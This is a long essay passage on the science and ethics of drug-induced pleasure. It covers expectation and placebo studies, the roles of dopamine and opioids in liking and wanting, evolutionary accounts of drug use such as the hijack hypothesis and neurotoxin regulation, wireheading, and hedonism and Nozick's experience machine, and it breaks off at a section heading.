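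Becker meant his account to cover every case of use for pleasure, so a single exception would refute it. Mary Jane Gibson, in *Points Roundtable, “Becoming a Marihuana User”*, quotes a man who felt the effects at once, "like a hammer". By contrast, the neuroscientist Carl Hart recalls in Points, a blog about the history of alcohol and drugs, that marijuana first left him disoriented and slightly frightened, and that many years passed before someone taught him to detect its pleasures. Hart thinks Becker's steps apply to all recreational drugs, but the interviews support the weaker claim that many marijuana users need to learn and some do not.

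### Expecting a stimulant

Becker's interviewees described the past from memory, and nobody had controlled what they smoked. An experimenter can vary the drug and the person's belief about it separately. Volkow and colleagues (2003) did this in *Expectation enhances the regional brain metabolic and the reinforcing effects of stimulants*, with 25 cocaine users and methylphenidate, the stimulant in Ritalin, which slows the removal of dopamine as cocaine does. There were four conditions, because the users expected either the drug or a placebo and received either one.

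Methylphenidate raised both the users' ratings of how "high" they felt and their brains' use of glucose, a sign of brain activity. Both increases were about 50 per cent larger when the users expected the drug. The difference in glucose use was significant in the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, and in part of the cerebellum. Users whose glucose use rose more in the thalamus also tended to feel higher.

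Users felt higher when they expected the drug, which is the opposite of what we would expect if a high were simply the feeling of a prediction error. Suppose the drug is worth 10. A user who expects a placebo gets an error of 10, while a user who fully expects the drug gets an error of 0, so the surprised user should feel higher. One brain region did respond more to the unexpected drug: the left side of the orbitofrontal cortex, behind the forehead, which the researchers linked to unexpected rewards.

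Some of the same researchers did not find the effect on ratings in a later experiment. Wang, Wiers and colleagues (2019), in *Expectation effects on brain dopamine responses to methylphenidate in cocaine use disorder*, gave the same dose to 23 cocaine users and 23 healthy volunteers. Expecting the drug raised their pulses slightly but had no overall effect on how "high" they felt or how much of a "rush" they got. In the healthy volunteers, expectation increased how much dopamine the drug released in two regions. In the cocaine users, expectation tended to reduce this release, although the researchers had predicted a larger increase in users than in volunteers.

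The participants may not have believed what the researchers told them. They knew that the researchers might deceive them, and nobody asked them afterwards what they had expected. The researchers also gave the placebo first and the drug second every day, which an observant participant could have noticed. These weaknesses might have hidden a real effect. But the 50 per cent figure comes from a single experiment with 25 people, and a similar experiment failed to reproduce it.

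A history of drug use also changes how the brain responds to methylphenidate. According to MDedge, a medical news site, the drug increased activity in the right orbitofrontal cortex of cocaine users, and this increase correlated with the craving they reported. In people who did not abuse drugs, it reduced activity there. Learning may partly explain the difference. The cocaine users in Wang's study had taken cocaine for an average of 18 years, so they had far more opportunity than the healthy volunteers to associate an injection or a puff of smoke with the drug's effects.

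### Beliefs about nicotine

Smokers learn a similar association every day. In *Belief about Nicotine Selectively Modulates Value and Reward Prediction Error Signals* (2015), Gu, Lohrenz and colleagues scanned the brains of 24 smokers on four visits. Before each scan, the smokers smoked a cigarette with or without nicotine, and the researchers told them, truthfully or not, which kind it was. In the scanner, the smokers made 200 investments in a series of simulated stock markets.

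When the cigarette contained nicotine but the smokers believed it did not, activity in the lower striatum followed the market's gains and losses less closely, and those gains and losses had less influence on the next investment. The researchers' measure of this influence was 2.75, compared with 3.82 when the smokers believed they had had nicotine, a difference of 28 per cent. The influence of prediction errors was lower by a similar proportion, at 0.16 compared with 0.22.

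Gu and colleagues conclude that a belief can "override the physical presence" of nicotine, which is too strong a description of a drop of about a quarter. The difference in the brain's response to prediction errors was also unclear when they looked only at parts of the striatum chosen in advance. The rewards in the game were money, so the experiment shows that a belief about a cigarette can affect how people learn from a different reward, but not that it affects how much they enjoy smoking.

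Gu, Lohrenz and colleagues (2016) then studied craving in *Belief about Nicotine Modulates Subjective Craving and Insula Activity in Deprived Smokers*. They used the same four conditions, but the 24 smokers had not smoked since midnight. An ordinary cigarette, with 0.6 mg of nicotine, reduced their craving only if they believed it contained nicotine. After a cigarette with a tenth as much nicotine, the belief made no difference to their craving. This time belief had no overall effect on how the smokers invested, so the earlier finding about learning may not apply to people who badly want a cigarette.

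The brain's response to nicotine can also vary with how much people believe they are taking. In *Nicotine-related beliefs induce dose-dependent responses in the human brain* (2024), smokers used an e-cigarette that always delivered the same amount of nicotine, but were told it was low, medium or high. The higher they believed the level was, the more active the thalamus became. Mount Sinai, the New York hospital group whose researchers ran the experiment, describes such effects of belief as similar to those of a drug. The study had only 20 participants, and activity in the thalamus does not measure pleasure.

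### How a drug and a belief combine

A cigarette delivers a drug that acts directly on the brain, along with a taste, a smell and a label that the smoker has learned to associate with the drug. The craving experiment suggests that the resulting reward cannot always be divided into an induced part and a learned part. Suppose that nicotine reduces a smoker's craving by 5 points if she knows it is there and by 0 if she does not, and that believing it is there when it is not also has no effect. Taking away either the drug or the belief would then remove all 5 points, so they cannot be divided between the two.

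Learning can also produce some of a drug's effects without the drug. Wang and colleagues list experiments in which people who merely expected methylphenidate, amphetamine or caffeine showed signs of dopamine release. A 2026 review, *Distinguishing caffeine expectancy from pharmacological effects*, reports that expecting caffeine can improve mood and attention. A drug's name or the sight of a pill acts as a learned cue, like the tone that a rat has learned to associate with sugar.

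Dopamine may not be responsible for all placebo effects. Jensen (2024), in *Placebo effects beyond dopamine*, describes an experiment in which healthy volunteers received drugs with opposite effects on dopamine. Neither drug changed how much relief the volunteers expected from a sham painkiller or how much they got.

Nicotine bypasses the senses and reaches its receptors whatever the smoker believes, but these results indicate that its subsequent effects depend partly on what she has learned. The evidence therefore does not fit an account in which addictive drugs simply skip the brain's more sophisticated processing.

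However, expectation affects the pleasure of food in much the same way. In *The expectations humans have of a pleasurable sensation asymmetrically shape neuronal responses*, people tasted hot sauce after seeing cues about how spicy it would be. Positive expectations made the experience more intense, and negative ones made it less pleasant, although the sauce was the same. So the influence of expectation does not make drug pleasure any more "learned" than the pleasure of a meal. A practical difference remains, since an experimenter can give someone a drug without their knowledge and see what it does alone.

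### Raising and lowering dopamine

Most of these drugs raise dopamine. People can say separately how much they like a reward and how much they want it. Robinson and Berridge cite several human studies in which lowering dopamine reduced how much people wanted rewards, including drugs, but not how much they liked them. This matches the results from rats.

Experiments that raise dopamine are less consistent. In 2001 Wayne Drevets and colleagues gave volunteers amphetamine and found that those who released more dopamine in the lower striatum felt more euphoric. A year later Marco Leyton and colleagues found that dopamine release after amphetamine correlated with wanting more of the drug. Both studies were very small and found only correlations. Euphoria and wanting tend to rise together after amphetamine, so these studies cannot show which of them dopamine causes.

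Across all 46 participants in Wang's experiment, people who released more dopamine tended to feel higher (a correlation of 0.39), but there was no reliable correlation among the cocaine users alone or the healthy volunteers alone. Differences between the two groups can produce this pattern. If every volunteer released 20 units of dopamine and gave a rating of 6, while every cocaine user released 10 units and gave a rating of 4, dopamine would predict the ratings perfectly across the whole sample but not at all within either group. The cocaine users did release less dopamine and feel less high, but they also differed from the volunteers in other ways that could explain their lower ratings, including years of tolerance to stimulants.

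The best evidence that dopamine can affect pleasure comes from an experiment with music. Laura Ferreri and colleagues reported in 2019 that L-DOPA, which the brain converts into dopamine, increased both the pleasure healthy people took in songs and the money they would pay for them. Risperidone, which blocks dopamine receptors, had the opposite effects. If dopamine produced only wanting, the drugs should have changed the payments but not the pleasure. However, much of the pleasure of music may lie in anticipating what comes next, in which case a change in wanting could affect enjoyment indirectly. That explanation is plausible for music but would be less so for the taste of sugar, which dopamine seems not to affect.

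### Dopamine dysregulation syndrome

L-DOPA is also the main treatment for Parkinson's disease. Most patients take it as prescribed, to make up for the dopamine their brains no longer produce enough of. Some, however, start to take far more than they need in order to move. They may hoard pills or get extra prescriptions, and they keep increasing the dose even when it causes violent involuntary movements. Neurologists call this dopamine dysregulation syndrome. Estimates from specialist clinics usually put it at about 3 or 4 per cent of treated patients.

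Robinson and Berridge call the syndrome addiction-like, and it is an important case for them because these patients take a drug whose main effect is to raise dopamine, and many had no earlier problem with drugs. If dopamine caused pleasure, the patients should be taking the pills because they enjoy them. Andrew Evans and colleagues tested this in 2006 by scanning a small group of patients with the syndrome after a dose of L-DOPA. These patients released more dopamine in the lower striatum than other Parkinson's patients did. Those who released the most said they wanted the drug more, but not that they liked it more.

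Patients may also take extra pills to avoid feeling bad. As each dose wears off, many become anxious and low as well as stiff, and another pill brings relief. This would fit the opponent-process theory, an older account of addiction in which the brain responds to each drug-induced pleasure with an opposing unpleasant state. That state grows with repeated use, until the user takes the drug mainly to escape it.

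Robinson and Berridge object that if distress were the main cause of addiction, relieving it would cure the addiction. Yet people often relapse months after withdrawal has ended, and one study of cocaine users found only modest symptoms during 28 days without the drug. The objection holds for cocaine but is weaker for Parkinson's disease, because patients' distress returns whenever their medicine wears off. Evans's result still supports the wanting explanation, since relief from distress does not explain why wanting rises with dopamine release when liking does not. But the study had few patients, and both explanations could be true of the same person.

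### Blocking the brain's own opioids

Opioids are the other main candidate for the chemical basis of pleasure, because injecting them into parts of the nucleus accumbens makes rats lick their lips more at sweet tastes. Buchel, Miedl and Sprenger (2018), in *Hedonic processing in humans is mediated by an opioidergic mechanism*, tested whether opioids play a similar role in people by using naloxone, which blocks opioid receptors and so stops the brain's own opioids from acting on them.

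Twenty-one heterosexual men did the task twice, once with naloxone and once with a placebo. A cue showed whether they could win money or an erotic picture, and whether the prize was large or small. The small erotic prize was a picture of a woman in a swimsuit, and the large one was a picture of a nude woman. The men then had to press a button at the right moment. If they succeeded, they saw the erotic picture or a picture of the money for a second and a half and rated how pleasant it was. If they failed, they saw a scrambled image and rated how frustrated they were.

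Naloxone clearly reduced the pleasure of the nude pictures. It reduced the pleasure of large sums of money less, and this effect was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In the scanner, naloxone also weakened the response to the more erotic pictures in the lower striatum, the amygdala and parts of the frontal cortex. This happened when the picture appeared but not while the men were waiting for it, as one would expect if opioids matter more for liking a reward than for wanting it. The men whose pleasure fell most also had the largest fall in hypothalamic activity.

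The comparison is informative because money is a secondary reinforcer, whereas an erotic picture is enjoyable in itself. If naloxone had merely made the men dull or inattentive, it should have affected their responses to both.

The difference between the two rewards is less certain than the article's abstract implies. For pictures the men actually received, the larger effect on erotic pictures had a p-value of 0.057, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. That figure comes from a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. An ordinary two-sided test would give about 0.11. The brain responses differed more clearly, especially in the amygdala.

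The clearest difference in the ratings was that naloxone made the men less frustrated at missing an erotic picture. This effect was significantly larger than the effect for money. But people are usually frustrated at missing something because they wanted it, so naloxone may have reduced wanting as well as liking. An earlier experiment in which people only looked at emotional pictures, some of them erotic, found no effect of naloxone on pleasure. Buchel and colleagues suggest that opioids matter more when people have worked for the picture, which would again tie the effect to motivation.

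Even so, opioids are more likely than dopamine drugs to induce pleasure itself. The evidence from people agrees with the evidence from rats. Lowering dopamine usually doesn't reduce liking, but blocking opioid receptors did in this experiment. Some long-term heroin users have also felt a strong high from a dose that released no detectable dopamine.

Blocking the brain's own opioids shows that they contribute to some pleasures, but heroin also reaches many regions where opioids do other things. Robinson and Berridge describe a study in which opioid users worked for a very low dose of morphine, even though they said it had no effect and believed it was a placebo. The users did not work for a real placebo. The morphine was therefore reinforcing without being noticeably pleasant, like the low doses of cocaine that other users chose without feeling anything.

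### Ratings and scans as measures of pleasure

Participants in these experiments often rate something other than pleasure. A cocaine user who reports feeling "high" may mean that he is enjoying himself, feels energetic, or recognises the drug. Becker's musician did not call his first experience a high until he had learned what the word meant. The 50 per cent rise in Volkow's experiment could have occurred because expectation increased the users' pleasure, or because it helped them notice and name the drug's effects.

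People may also misreport what they feel. The men in the naloxone experiment rated money as more pleasant than erotic pictures, but their skin conductance, a measure of sweating and arousal, rose more for the erotic pictures. Buchel and colleagues suspect that embarrassment lowered the ratings, but acknowledge that the men may have preferred the money. Berridge (2018) adds in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* that paying close attention to a pleasure can weaken it, so asking people to rate a pleasure may change the rating they give.

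Some reactions change people's behavior without changing their ratings of how they feel. Berridge describes an experiment in which thirsty people saw happy or angry faces too briefly to notice them. The faces did not change their mood ratings. But people who had seen happy faces poured and drank more of a fruit drink, and would pay more for it, than those who had seen neutral faces. Angry faces had the opposite effect. Berridge takes this as evidence of an emotional reaction without a feeling. It could also be a feeling too faint or brief to report, and no rating scale could distinguish the two.

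Even with brain scans, researchers can identify a pattern of activity as pleasure only by comparing it with what people report. The scans in these experiments also measured different things. Glucose use reflects the work of all kinds of neurons, which Wang and colleagues give as a reason their dopamine results differed from Volkow's. The dopamine scans lasted an hour, so they could not separate the first rush from what came after. The functional scans of the smokers and the men given naloxone were much faster, but they tracked blood oxygen and could not identify the chemical involved.

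A better experiment could give the same people an opioid on one day and a stimulant on another. Participants would rate how pleasant they felt, how much they wanted another dose and how strong the drug seemed, both when they knew what they were getting and when they did not. If opioids mainly produce liking and dopamine mainly produces wanting, the opioid should raise ratings of pleasantness more than ratings of wanting, and the stimulant should do the reverse.

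## Evolutionary evidence on whether drugs exploit a weakness

A brain scan can show that heroin and food affect some of the same circuits, but not what those circuits evolved to do. People who say that drugs hijack the brain usually rely on the claim that reward systems evolved to respond to food, sex and other things that helped animals survive and reproduce, and that drugs now trigger these systems without bringing those benefits.

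### The hijack hypothesis

In *Psychoactive drug use in evolutionary perspective* (1997), the psychiatrist Randolph Nesse and Kent Berridge argue that drugs exploit a weakness. Pure drugs and direct routes into the body, such as injection, are new in evolutionary terms. They act on ancient brain mechanisms and bypass the systems that normally process information about a situation. A drug that feels good therefore gives "a false signal of a fitness benefit", where fitness means success in leaving descendants. People may keep taking it after it has stopped giving them pleasure. Nesse and Berridge call such drugs "inherently pathogenic", meaning harmful by nature.

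Hagen, Roulette and Sullivan (2013), in *Explaining Human Recreational Use of ‘pesticides’*, collected similar statements from much-cited reviews. Ann Kelley and Berridge attributed the discovery of drugs to a "quirk of evolutionary fate". Steven Hyman described addiction as a "pathological usurpation" of learning and memory. Roy Wise argued that addiction is recent because it largely depends on fire for smoking, syringes for injecting, and corks and bottles for storing alcohol. As recently as 2025, Nora Volkow, the director of NIDA, said that drugs are "basically hijacking" the brain's main motivational circuit (quoted in Hagen, 2025, *The Pleistocene transition to meat eating*).

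Hagen and his co-authors named this the hijack hypothesis and objected that researchers treat it as a truism. The hypothesis holds that our ancestors had little exposure to such drugs and gained nothing from them, and either claim could be false.

### Plant toxins and ancient exposure

Plants make nicotine, cocaine, caffeine and morphine to defend themselves. *Revealing the paradox of drug reward in human evolution* (Sullivan, Hagen and Hammerstein, 2008) describes an experiment in which tobacco plants altered to make less nicotine lost about three times as much leaf to animals as normal plants. Sullivan and colleagues find it paradoxical that people seek out chemicals that evolved to punish animals for eating plants.

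A plant's chemical defence only has to work on the animals that eat the plant, so a chemical that poisons caterpillars might happen to give primates pleasure. Sullivan and colleagues accept that this could be true of a few toxins. But they point out that people who try tobacco for the first time usually feel sick, so the human body reacts to nicotine as a poison.

Their evidence for ancient exposure comes mainly from the liver, where cytochrome P450 enzymes break down foreign chemicals, including most drugs. If these enzymes had stopped being useful, random mutations would gradually have disabled them. Researchers sequenced 11 of the genes for these enzymes in 93 people and compared genetic differences that change the enzyme with differences that don't. Without selection, the two kinds should be about equally common, after adjusting for how many places in the gene each can occur. The differences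 that change the enzyme were only 27 per cent as common as those that don't. For the gene for the main enzyme that breaks down nicotine, the figure was 8 per cent.

This is good evidence that selection has preserved human defences against foreign chemicals. It is weaker evidence of exposure to drugs, because the same enzymes also break down plant chemicals that have no effect on the mind. Hagen and his co-authors accept that human exposure to nicotine is new in evolutionary terms, but they argue that the wild plants our ancestors ate contained similar compounds.

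Nesse and Berridge could accept all this, since their argument was about pure drugs and direct routes. Sullivan and colleagues reply that wild tobacco generally contains more nicotine than modern brands, and that traditional societies found ways to free a drug chemically and absorb it through the mouth, so that it did not pass through the liver first. They concede that heroin may be truly new, but note that only 0.2 per cent of Americans in a 2004 survey used it, while 34 per cent used tobacco. These figures are a good reason not to base a general theory of drug use on heroin, but the hijack hypothesis could still be true of heroin even if it is false of tobacco.

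### The neurotoxin-regulation model

Ancient exposure to plant toxins would explain why people have defences against them, but not why people seek the toxins out. Hagen and his colleagues therefore propose that the toxins also brought a benefit, and that the brain evolved to regulate how much people take. The main benefit they suggest is protection against parasites, especially intestinal worms. Farmers have long used nicotine to rid livestock of worms.

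Nicotine makes a healthy tobacco hornworm, a type of caterpillar, use its food less efficiently. But some hornworms have wasp larvae living inside them, and nicotine seems to harm the larvae more than the hornworm. Infected hornworms grow more efficiently with nicotine in their food than without it.

Suppose that a dose of nicotine reduces a person's health by 2 units but kills worms that would have reduced it by 5. An infected person gains 3 units by taking it, while an uninfected person loses 2. If the dose would also harm a pregnant woman's fetus, the total harm might be 8 units, and she would lose 3 even if she had worms. The model therefore predicts that people will take more of a toxin when they are infected, and that pregnant and breastfeeding women will avoid it. It also predicts that children will avoid it, because nicotine can disrupt a developing brain.

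In the model, taste receptors and other chemical sensors detect the toxin, and the brain uses this information, along with learning and other people's warnings, to adjust the dose. Hagen and his co-authors compare this to the appetite for salt. They point out that smokers adjust how they smoke to keep the nicotine in their blood fairly constant, and that fatal overdoses are rare. But an ordinary reward system could produce the same pattern without a special appetite for small amounts of poison, as long as too much nicotine makes people feel ill.

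### Why children rarely use drugs

Children's behaviour fits the model well. In an international survey of 85,052 people who had used alcohol, tobacco, cannabis or cocaine, almost nobody except some drinkers remembered starting before the age of 10, and nearly everyone had started by 20. Blood tests support these reports. Among 5,932 American children aged 3 to 10, only 33 had more than 10 nanograms per millilitre of cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine. Smokers usually have about 100, while the highest level among the children was 32.4, which heavy exposure to second-hand smoke could explain.

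Hagen and his co-authors argue that the hijack hypothesis predicts that children will be drawn to drugs, since their love of sugar shows that they have working reward systems to hijack. Adult restrictions may not fully explain why children rarely use drugs, because American children also drink very little coffee, which adults make much less effort to keep from them.

This argument rests on a stronger prediction than the hijack hypothesis makes. A drug can only reward people who have taken it, and a child who hates the taste of coffee won't drink enough to feel what caffeine does. A general dislike of bitterness is enough to explain why such children avoid coffee. Sugar hides the bitterness in soft drinks, and American children get about as much caffeine from them as adults do. Hagen and his co-authors reasonably suspect that the children drink them for the sugar, but any aversion to the toxin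 itself is still too weak to stop them.

A better test would be whether children who have tried drugs are attracted to them and abstain only through self-control. Hagen and his co-authors say that such a finding would support the hijack hypothesis, but nobody could ethically give children nicotine to find out.

### Why fewer women smoke

About 30 per cent of men smoke in both developed and developing countries. Among women, 17.2 per cent smoke in developed countries and 3.1 per cent in developing ones. Women in developing countries have more children on average, so they spend more of their lives pregnant or breastfeeding.

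Hagen, Garfield and Sullivan (2016), in *The low prevalence of female smoking in the developing world*, compared fetal protection with gender inequality as explanations for why few women smoke in developing countries, using data from up to 173 countries. When the fertility rate was one standard deviation higher, the predicted rate of smoking among women was 23 to 42 per cent lower. Women smoked more in countries where they were more equal to men, so both explanations had some support. Unexpectedly, men also smoked less where fertility was higher, which fetal protection cannot explain, though the effect was smaller than in women.

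Hagen's newer data cover 3.7 million people in 67 low- and middle-income countries. The odds of using tobacco were 16 per cent lower among pregnant women and 12 per cent lower among breastfeeding women. If 5 per cent of other women used tobacco, about 4.2 per cent of otherwise similar pregnant women would. Marriage made a bigger difference. Married women had 24 per cent lower odds of using tobacco, while married men had 20 per cent higher odds. A defence against toxins does not explain why married men use more tobacco, so social customs probably matter too.

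Some women may also hide their smoking. In a large Korean study, blood or urine tests identified 2.36 times as many female smokers as self-reports did, compared with 1.12 times as many male smokers. But even by the tests, 50 per cent of men smoked and only 13.9 per cent of women.

*Understanding female smoking in urban China* describes a social explanation for the gap in smoking between men and women. In many rich countries men took up smoking first and women followed, often encouraged by advertising that associated cigarettes with emancipation. Hagen and his colleagues suggest that the gap narrowed partly because women were having fewer children. Family size, income and women's freedom have often changed together, so comparing countries is a poor way to separate their effects.

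### Smoking and worms among the Aka

The Aka, foragers in the Congo Basin, provide the most direct test of the proposed benefit. They have many intestinal worms, and 95 per cent of the men but few of the women smoke. Roulette (2015), in *Behavioral Ecology of Tobacco and Cannabis Use Among Aka Foragers*, found that men with more cotinine in their saliva had fewer worms and were less likely to be reinfected after treatment.

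A man's health or wealth might affect both how much he smokes and how many worms he has. Roulette therefore also looked at inherited differences in how quickly men break down nicotine. Among younger and older men, those with slow versions of the enzyme had fewer worms. This is better evidence, because a man's wealth cannot change which version he inherits. It is not clear why the result would hold only for younger and older men.

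Roulette also gave some men a deworming drug and others a placebo. Two weeks later, cotinine was lower in the men who had received the drug. The model predicts this if men smoke less when they have fewer worms to kill. But cotinine depends on how fast the body processes nicotine as well as on how much a man smokes, and infection can change how fast the body breaks down drugs.

According to WSU News' *Medical marijuana*, Hagen himself cautions that nobody has directly shown that nicotine kills worms in humans. *Central Australian Aboriginal women's pregnancy, labour and birth outcomes* reports that 5 per cent of women who chewed tobacco had anaemia, compared with 26 per cent of those who used none. The paper suggests that swallowed tobacco juice may have reduced the number of worms, but the study did not measure parasites. These women's tobacco use also shows that any aversion to it during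 pregnancy can be overcome.

Comparisons between countries have been harder to interpret. *Cross-national variation in smoking prevalence versus parasite load* (Kaspari, 2017) found that where infectious disease was more common, women smoked more and men smoked less. Kaspari suggests women smoke more to fight infection but never enough to clear it, while men who smoke a lot have fewer infections. If both a rise and a fall in smoking can support the model, this comparison doesn't test it.

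Even if smoking protects the Aka, it doesn't follow that people evolved a taste for it. *High prevalence of cannabis use among Aka foragers of the Congo Basin* (Roulette, Kazanji and colleagues) reports that Aka men who used more cannabis had fewer worms. But *Patterns of Cannabis Use among Congo Basin Hunter-Gatherers* (Roulette and Hewlett, 2018) reports that people in the region have used cannabis for less than two centuries. Any benefit from it could be a lucky side effect. The model requires that people with a stronger taste for such toxins left more descendants over many generations.

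Hagen, Blackwell and colleagues (2023), in *Homo medicus*, argue that this taste became more useful about 2.6 million years ago, when our ancestors began to eat more meat and caught more diseases from animals. They cite a Neanderthal with a tooth abscess whose hardened dental plaque contained traces that suggest yarrow, chamomile and poplar, which contains a chemical related to aspirin. The Neanderthal may have been taking medicine, but none of these plants is a recreational drug. The evidence that people have long been exposed to plant toxins is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they evolved to seek them.

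### Sweeteners and processed food

Sweeteners such as saccharin falsely signal calories without bypassing the senses. The essayist Brian Tomasik (2014) points out that the neural network that makes sugar taste good to an animal cannot distinguish a convincing sweetener from sugar.

Animals can partly learn to value a sweetener less, because the gut's reward signals do not follow it as they follow sugar. But the rats that chose saccharin over cocaine kept choosing it day after day, so learning evidently doesn't remove all of the inherited value of sweetness.

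Processed food may interfere with the correction itself. Dana Small and Alexandra DiFeliceantonio argued in *Science* in 2019 that the brain learns the value of foods from signals the gut sends after a meal, and that processed foods make these signals less accurate. Small's group had earlier varied the sweetness and calories of drinks separately. The metabolic response was larger when the sweetness was in proportion to the calories. Some drinks with fewer calories produced a larger response than drinks with more, and people came to like the flavours of those lower-calorie drinks more.

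In a 2024 experiment with mice, McDougle and colleagues found that fat and sugar in the gut act on separate nerve pathways to the brain. Activating both pathways together released more dopamine and caused more overeating than activating either alone, even when the calories were the same. A doughnut, which is rich in both, might therefore produce a stronger reward signal than its calories would justify. Because the doughnut does supply calories, the signal would exaggerate a real benefit.

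Alcohol is both a food and a drug. Yeast turns each molecule of glucose into two molecules of ethanol. Hagen and his co-authors note that ethanol has 7 calories per gram, compared with 4 for glucose. An animal that eats fermenting fruit gets energy along with a drug that acts directly on its brain.

### Selection against wireheading

An animal that spent its life stimulating its own reward system would leave few descendants. Tomasik argues that if a drug is common enough in an animal's environment, selection will eventually favour animals that don't find it very rewarding.

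The effect of selection depends on how many generations it has acted over. Suppose that half of a population carries a gene that makes injected drugs more rewarding, and that carriers leave 5 per cent fewer descendants per generation. In a simple model, 41 per cent would still carry the gene after seven generations, roughly the time since the hypodermic syringe was invented, but fewer than 1 per cent would after 100 generations. People could therefore still be vulnerable to injected heroin even if selection had made them resistant to drugs that their ancestors chewed.

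Selection can also fail to remove an old weakness. Lung cancer usually kills smokers after they have had their children, so it has little effect on how many children they have. A mutation that made drugs less rewarding might also make food less rewarding, because drugs and food act on many of the same neurons.

Tomasik suggests that some animals may avoid wireheading without selection against it. Most would not know how to do it, and those that knew how might care about things other than their own reward. For example, he represents a parent's goal as her own happiness plus half the happiness of each child. If she and her two children each have a happiness of 10, the total is 10 + 5 + 5 = 20.

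Suppose a device could raise her happiness to 18 and convince her that both children were at 20, when in fact her neglect had reduced them to 0. If she judges the device by what would really happen, the total is 18, and she should refuse it. If she judges it by what she would believe afterwards, the total is 18 + 10 + 10 = 38, and she should accept it. Her concern for her children leads her to refuse the device only if she wants them to be happy, not just to believe that they are.

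Tomasik calls his argument speculative, and the evidence from electrodes shows its limits. A rat doesn't need an idea of reward to start stimulating itself, because the current reinforces whatever the rat did just before. People can understand what a device or drug is doing to them and still fail to stop using it, as the woman with the thalamic electrode did. Tomasik notes that different brain systems compete to control behaviour. Caring about other things is a good reason not to start wireheading, but it may not be enough to make someone stop once they have started.

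### Evolved function, misreport and harm

If what a pleasure represents depends on its function, as some theories hold, evolutionary evidence can help show whether the pleasure is false. Both accounts of tobacco imply that it is false for most smokers today. If the hijack hypothesis is right, their pleasure represents a benefit that tobacco never had. If the neurotoxin-regulation model is right, it represents protection against parasites, which smokers without parasites don't get. An Aka man with worms might get that protection, so his pleasure could be accurate.

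A reward system's function depends on what helped past animals leave descendants, so that function doesn't determine whether a drug harms someone. A man without worms may get no evolutionary benefit from smoking, but smoking is bad for him because it damages his lungs and heart. Even if smoking did rid an Aka man of worms, it could still give him cancer.

Interfering with an evolved function can also do people good. Nesse, in *An evolutionary perspective on substance abuse*, points out that people routinely and safely use drugs to block pain, coughing and anxiety, although all three are useful defences. He explains this by the relatively small harm involved. If coughing does 1 unit of harm to health and failing to cough when necessary does 100, coughing is worthwhile whenever there is more than a 1 per cent chance that it is needed, so most coughs may be unnecessary. Someone who takes cough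 medicine to sleep is usually better off, even though the medicine suppresses an evolved defence.

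## Ethical arguments about induced pleasure and the charge of hacking

A drug can interfere with a natural function without being objectionable, as cough medicine does when it suppresses the cough reflex. People who call induced pleasure a hack therefore need a more specific objection than interference. They could argue that it bypasses the normal sources of pleasure, signals a benefit that isn't there, or causes harm.

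### Five cases

These complaints apply to different things. The table shows which ones apply to a tone that comes before food, saccharin for a hungry person, morphine after surgery, repeated cocaine use and an electrode in a reward circuit.

| Case | Bypass | Misreport | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone before food | No | No, if food follows | No |
| Saccharin for a hungry person | No | Yes | Usually no |
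| Morphine after surgery | Yes | Disputed | Usually no |
| Repeated cocaine use | Yes | Disputed | Often |
| Electrode | Yes | Disputed | Depends on the patient and site |

Saccharin gives a false signal of calories through the normal sense of taste, and this is usually harmless. A hungry person who drinks a diet cola loses little if she can eat afterwards. It would harm her if she were starving and drank it instead of eating.

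Relief from pain usually comes when an injury heals, but a patient given morphine after surgery feels relief while her wound is still fresh. Evaluativists might call her comfort false, though imperativists could not. Even on the evaluativist view, the pain might be less accurate than the comfort, because it prompts her to protect a wound that surgeons have already closed and nurses are watching.

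Cocaine and electrodes raise a further difficulty because researchers disagree about what the signal they alter normally indicates. Whether an electrode does harm varies from patient to patient. The woman with the thalamic electrode neglected her family, while the man with narcolepsy used his to stay awake.

Anyone who objects to cocaine because it bypasses the senses should also object to morphine after surgery. Anyone who objects to pleasures that give the body a false signal should object to diet cola, which tastes sweet but contains no sugar. Few people object to morphine after surgery or to diet cola. An objection based on harm fits most people's judgments better, but the harm has to be shown case by case, and sugar can do harm too.

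### The hedonist defence

Hedonism about well-being is the theory that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person living it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* classifies it as a mental-state theory, which holds that nothing can be good or bad for us unless it affects our consciousness. On such a theory, winning a Nobel Prize is good for the winner only because of the experiences it leads to.

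Suppose a woman feels contented for an hour because a friend has recovered from an illness. On another day, a drug gives her an hour of contentment that feels exactly the same. If pleasure is the only thing that is good for her in itself, and both hours contain the same amount of it, they are equally good for her in themselves. The cause of the pleasure could matter only by changing how the hour feels or what happens afterwards.

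A hedonist can therefore still advise her against the drug. If the hour adds 10 to her well-being and the craving and debts that follow subtract 30, she ends up 20 worse off. The same calculation favours morphine for a patient who would otherwise spend the night in pain.

This argument does not depend on whether pleasure can be false, because the woman enjoys her drug-induced contentment just as much even if it misrepresents her situation. A critic who rejects the conclusion has to show that something other than experience matters to how well her life goes.

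### Nozick's experience machine

In *The Experience Machine*, the American philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) tried to show that we care about more than how our lives feel. He imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. Neuropsychologists would stimulate your brain so that you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your head, unaware that you were there. Nozick thought that we would refuse to plug in because we also want to do things, to be a certain sort of person, and to be in contact with a reality that people have not made.

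In a 1989 version, he added that we want our emotions to be fitting. He described a man who is proud of his art and happy with his family. The man's pleasure is real, but the critics only pretend to admire his work, his wife is having affairs and his children detest him. Few parents would want this life for a child, even if the child never found out.

If Nozick is right, an induced pleasure can lack something valuable even when it does no harm. But his machine also deceives people, which most drugs don't do. A heroin user usually knows she has taken heroin, and she need not believe that she has written a novel. Nozick allowed that the machine might provide pleasures that were "quite acceptable in limited doses". His argument is therefore stronger against a lifetime of induced pleasure than against an evening of it.

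In 2018, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven tested a case closer to drug use by replacing the experience machine with a pill. The share of people who chose pleasure rose from 29 to 53 per cent. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the pill changes how people feel but not how they perceive the world, so they were choosing between pleasure and feelings that suit their circumstances. This suggests that much of the resistance to the machine comes from not wanting to lose touch with the world. People are also more used to pills than to such machines, which may account for some of the difference.

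Even if nearly everyone refused to plug into Nozick's experience machine, that would not show that contact with reality is good in itself. Most people value money, but that does not make money valuable for its own sake. Nozick's argument works best as an inference to the best explanation, in which people refuse because reality matters, so critics have looked for other explanations. In a study by the philosopher Dan Weijers, about a third of those who refused seemed to ignore the terms of the thought experiment, for example by worrying that the machine would break down.

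### Starting inside the machine

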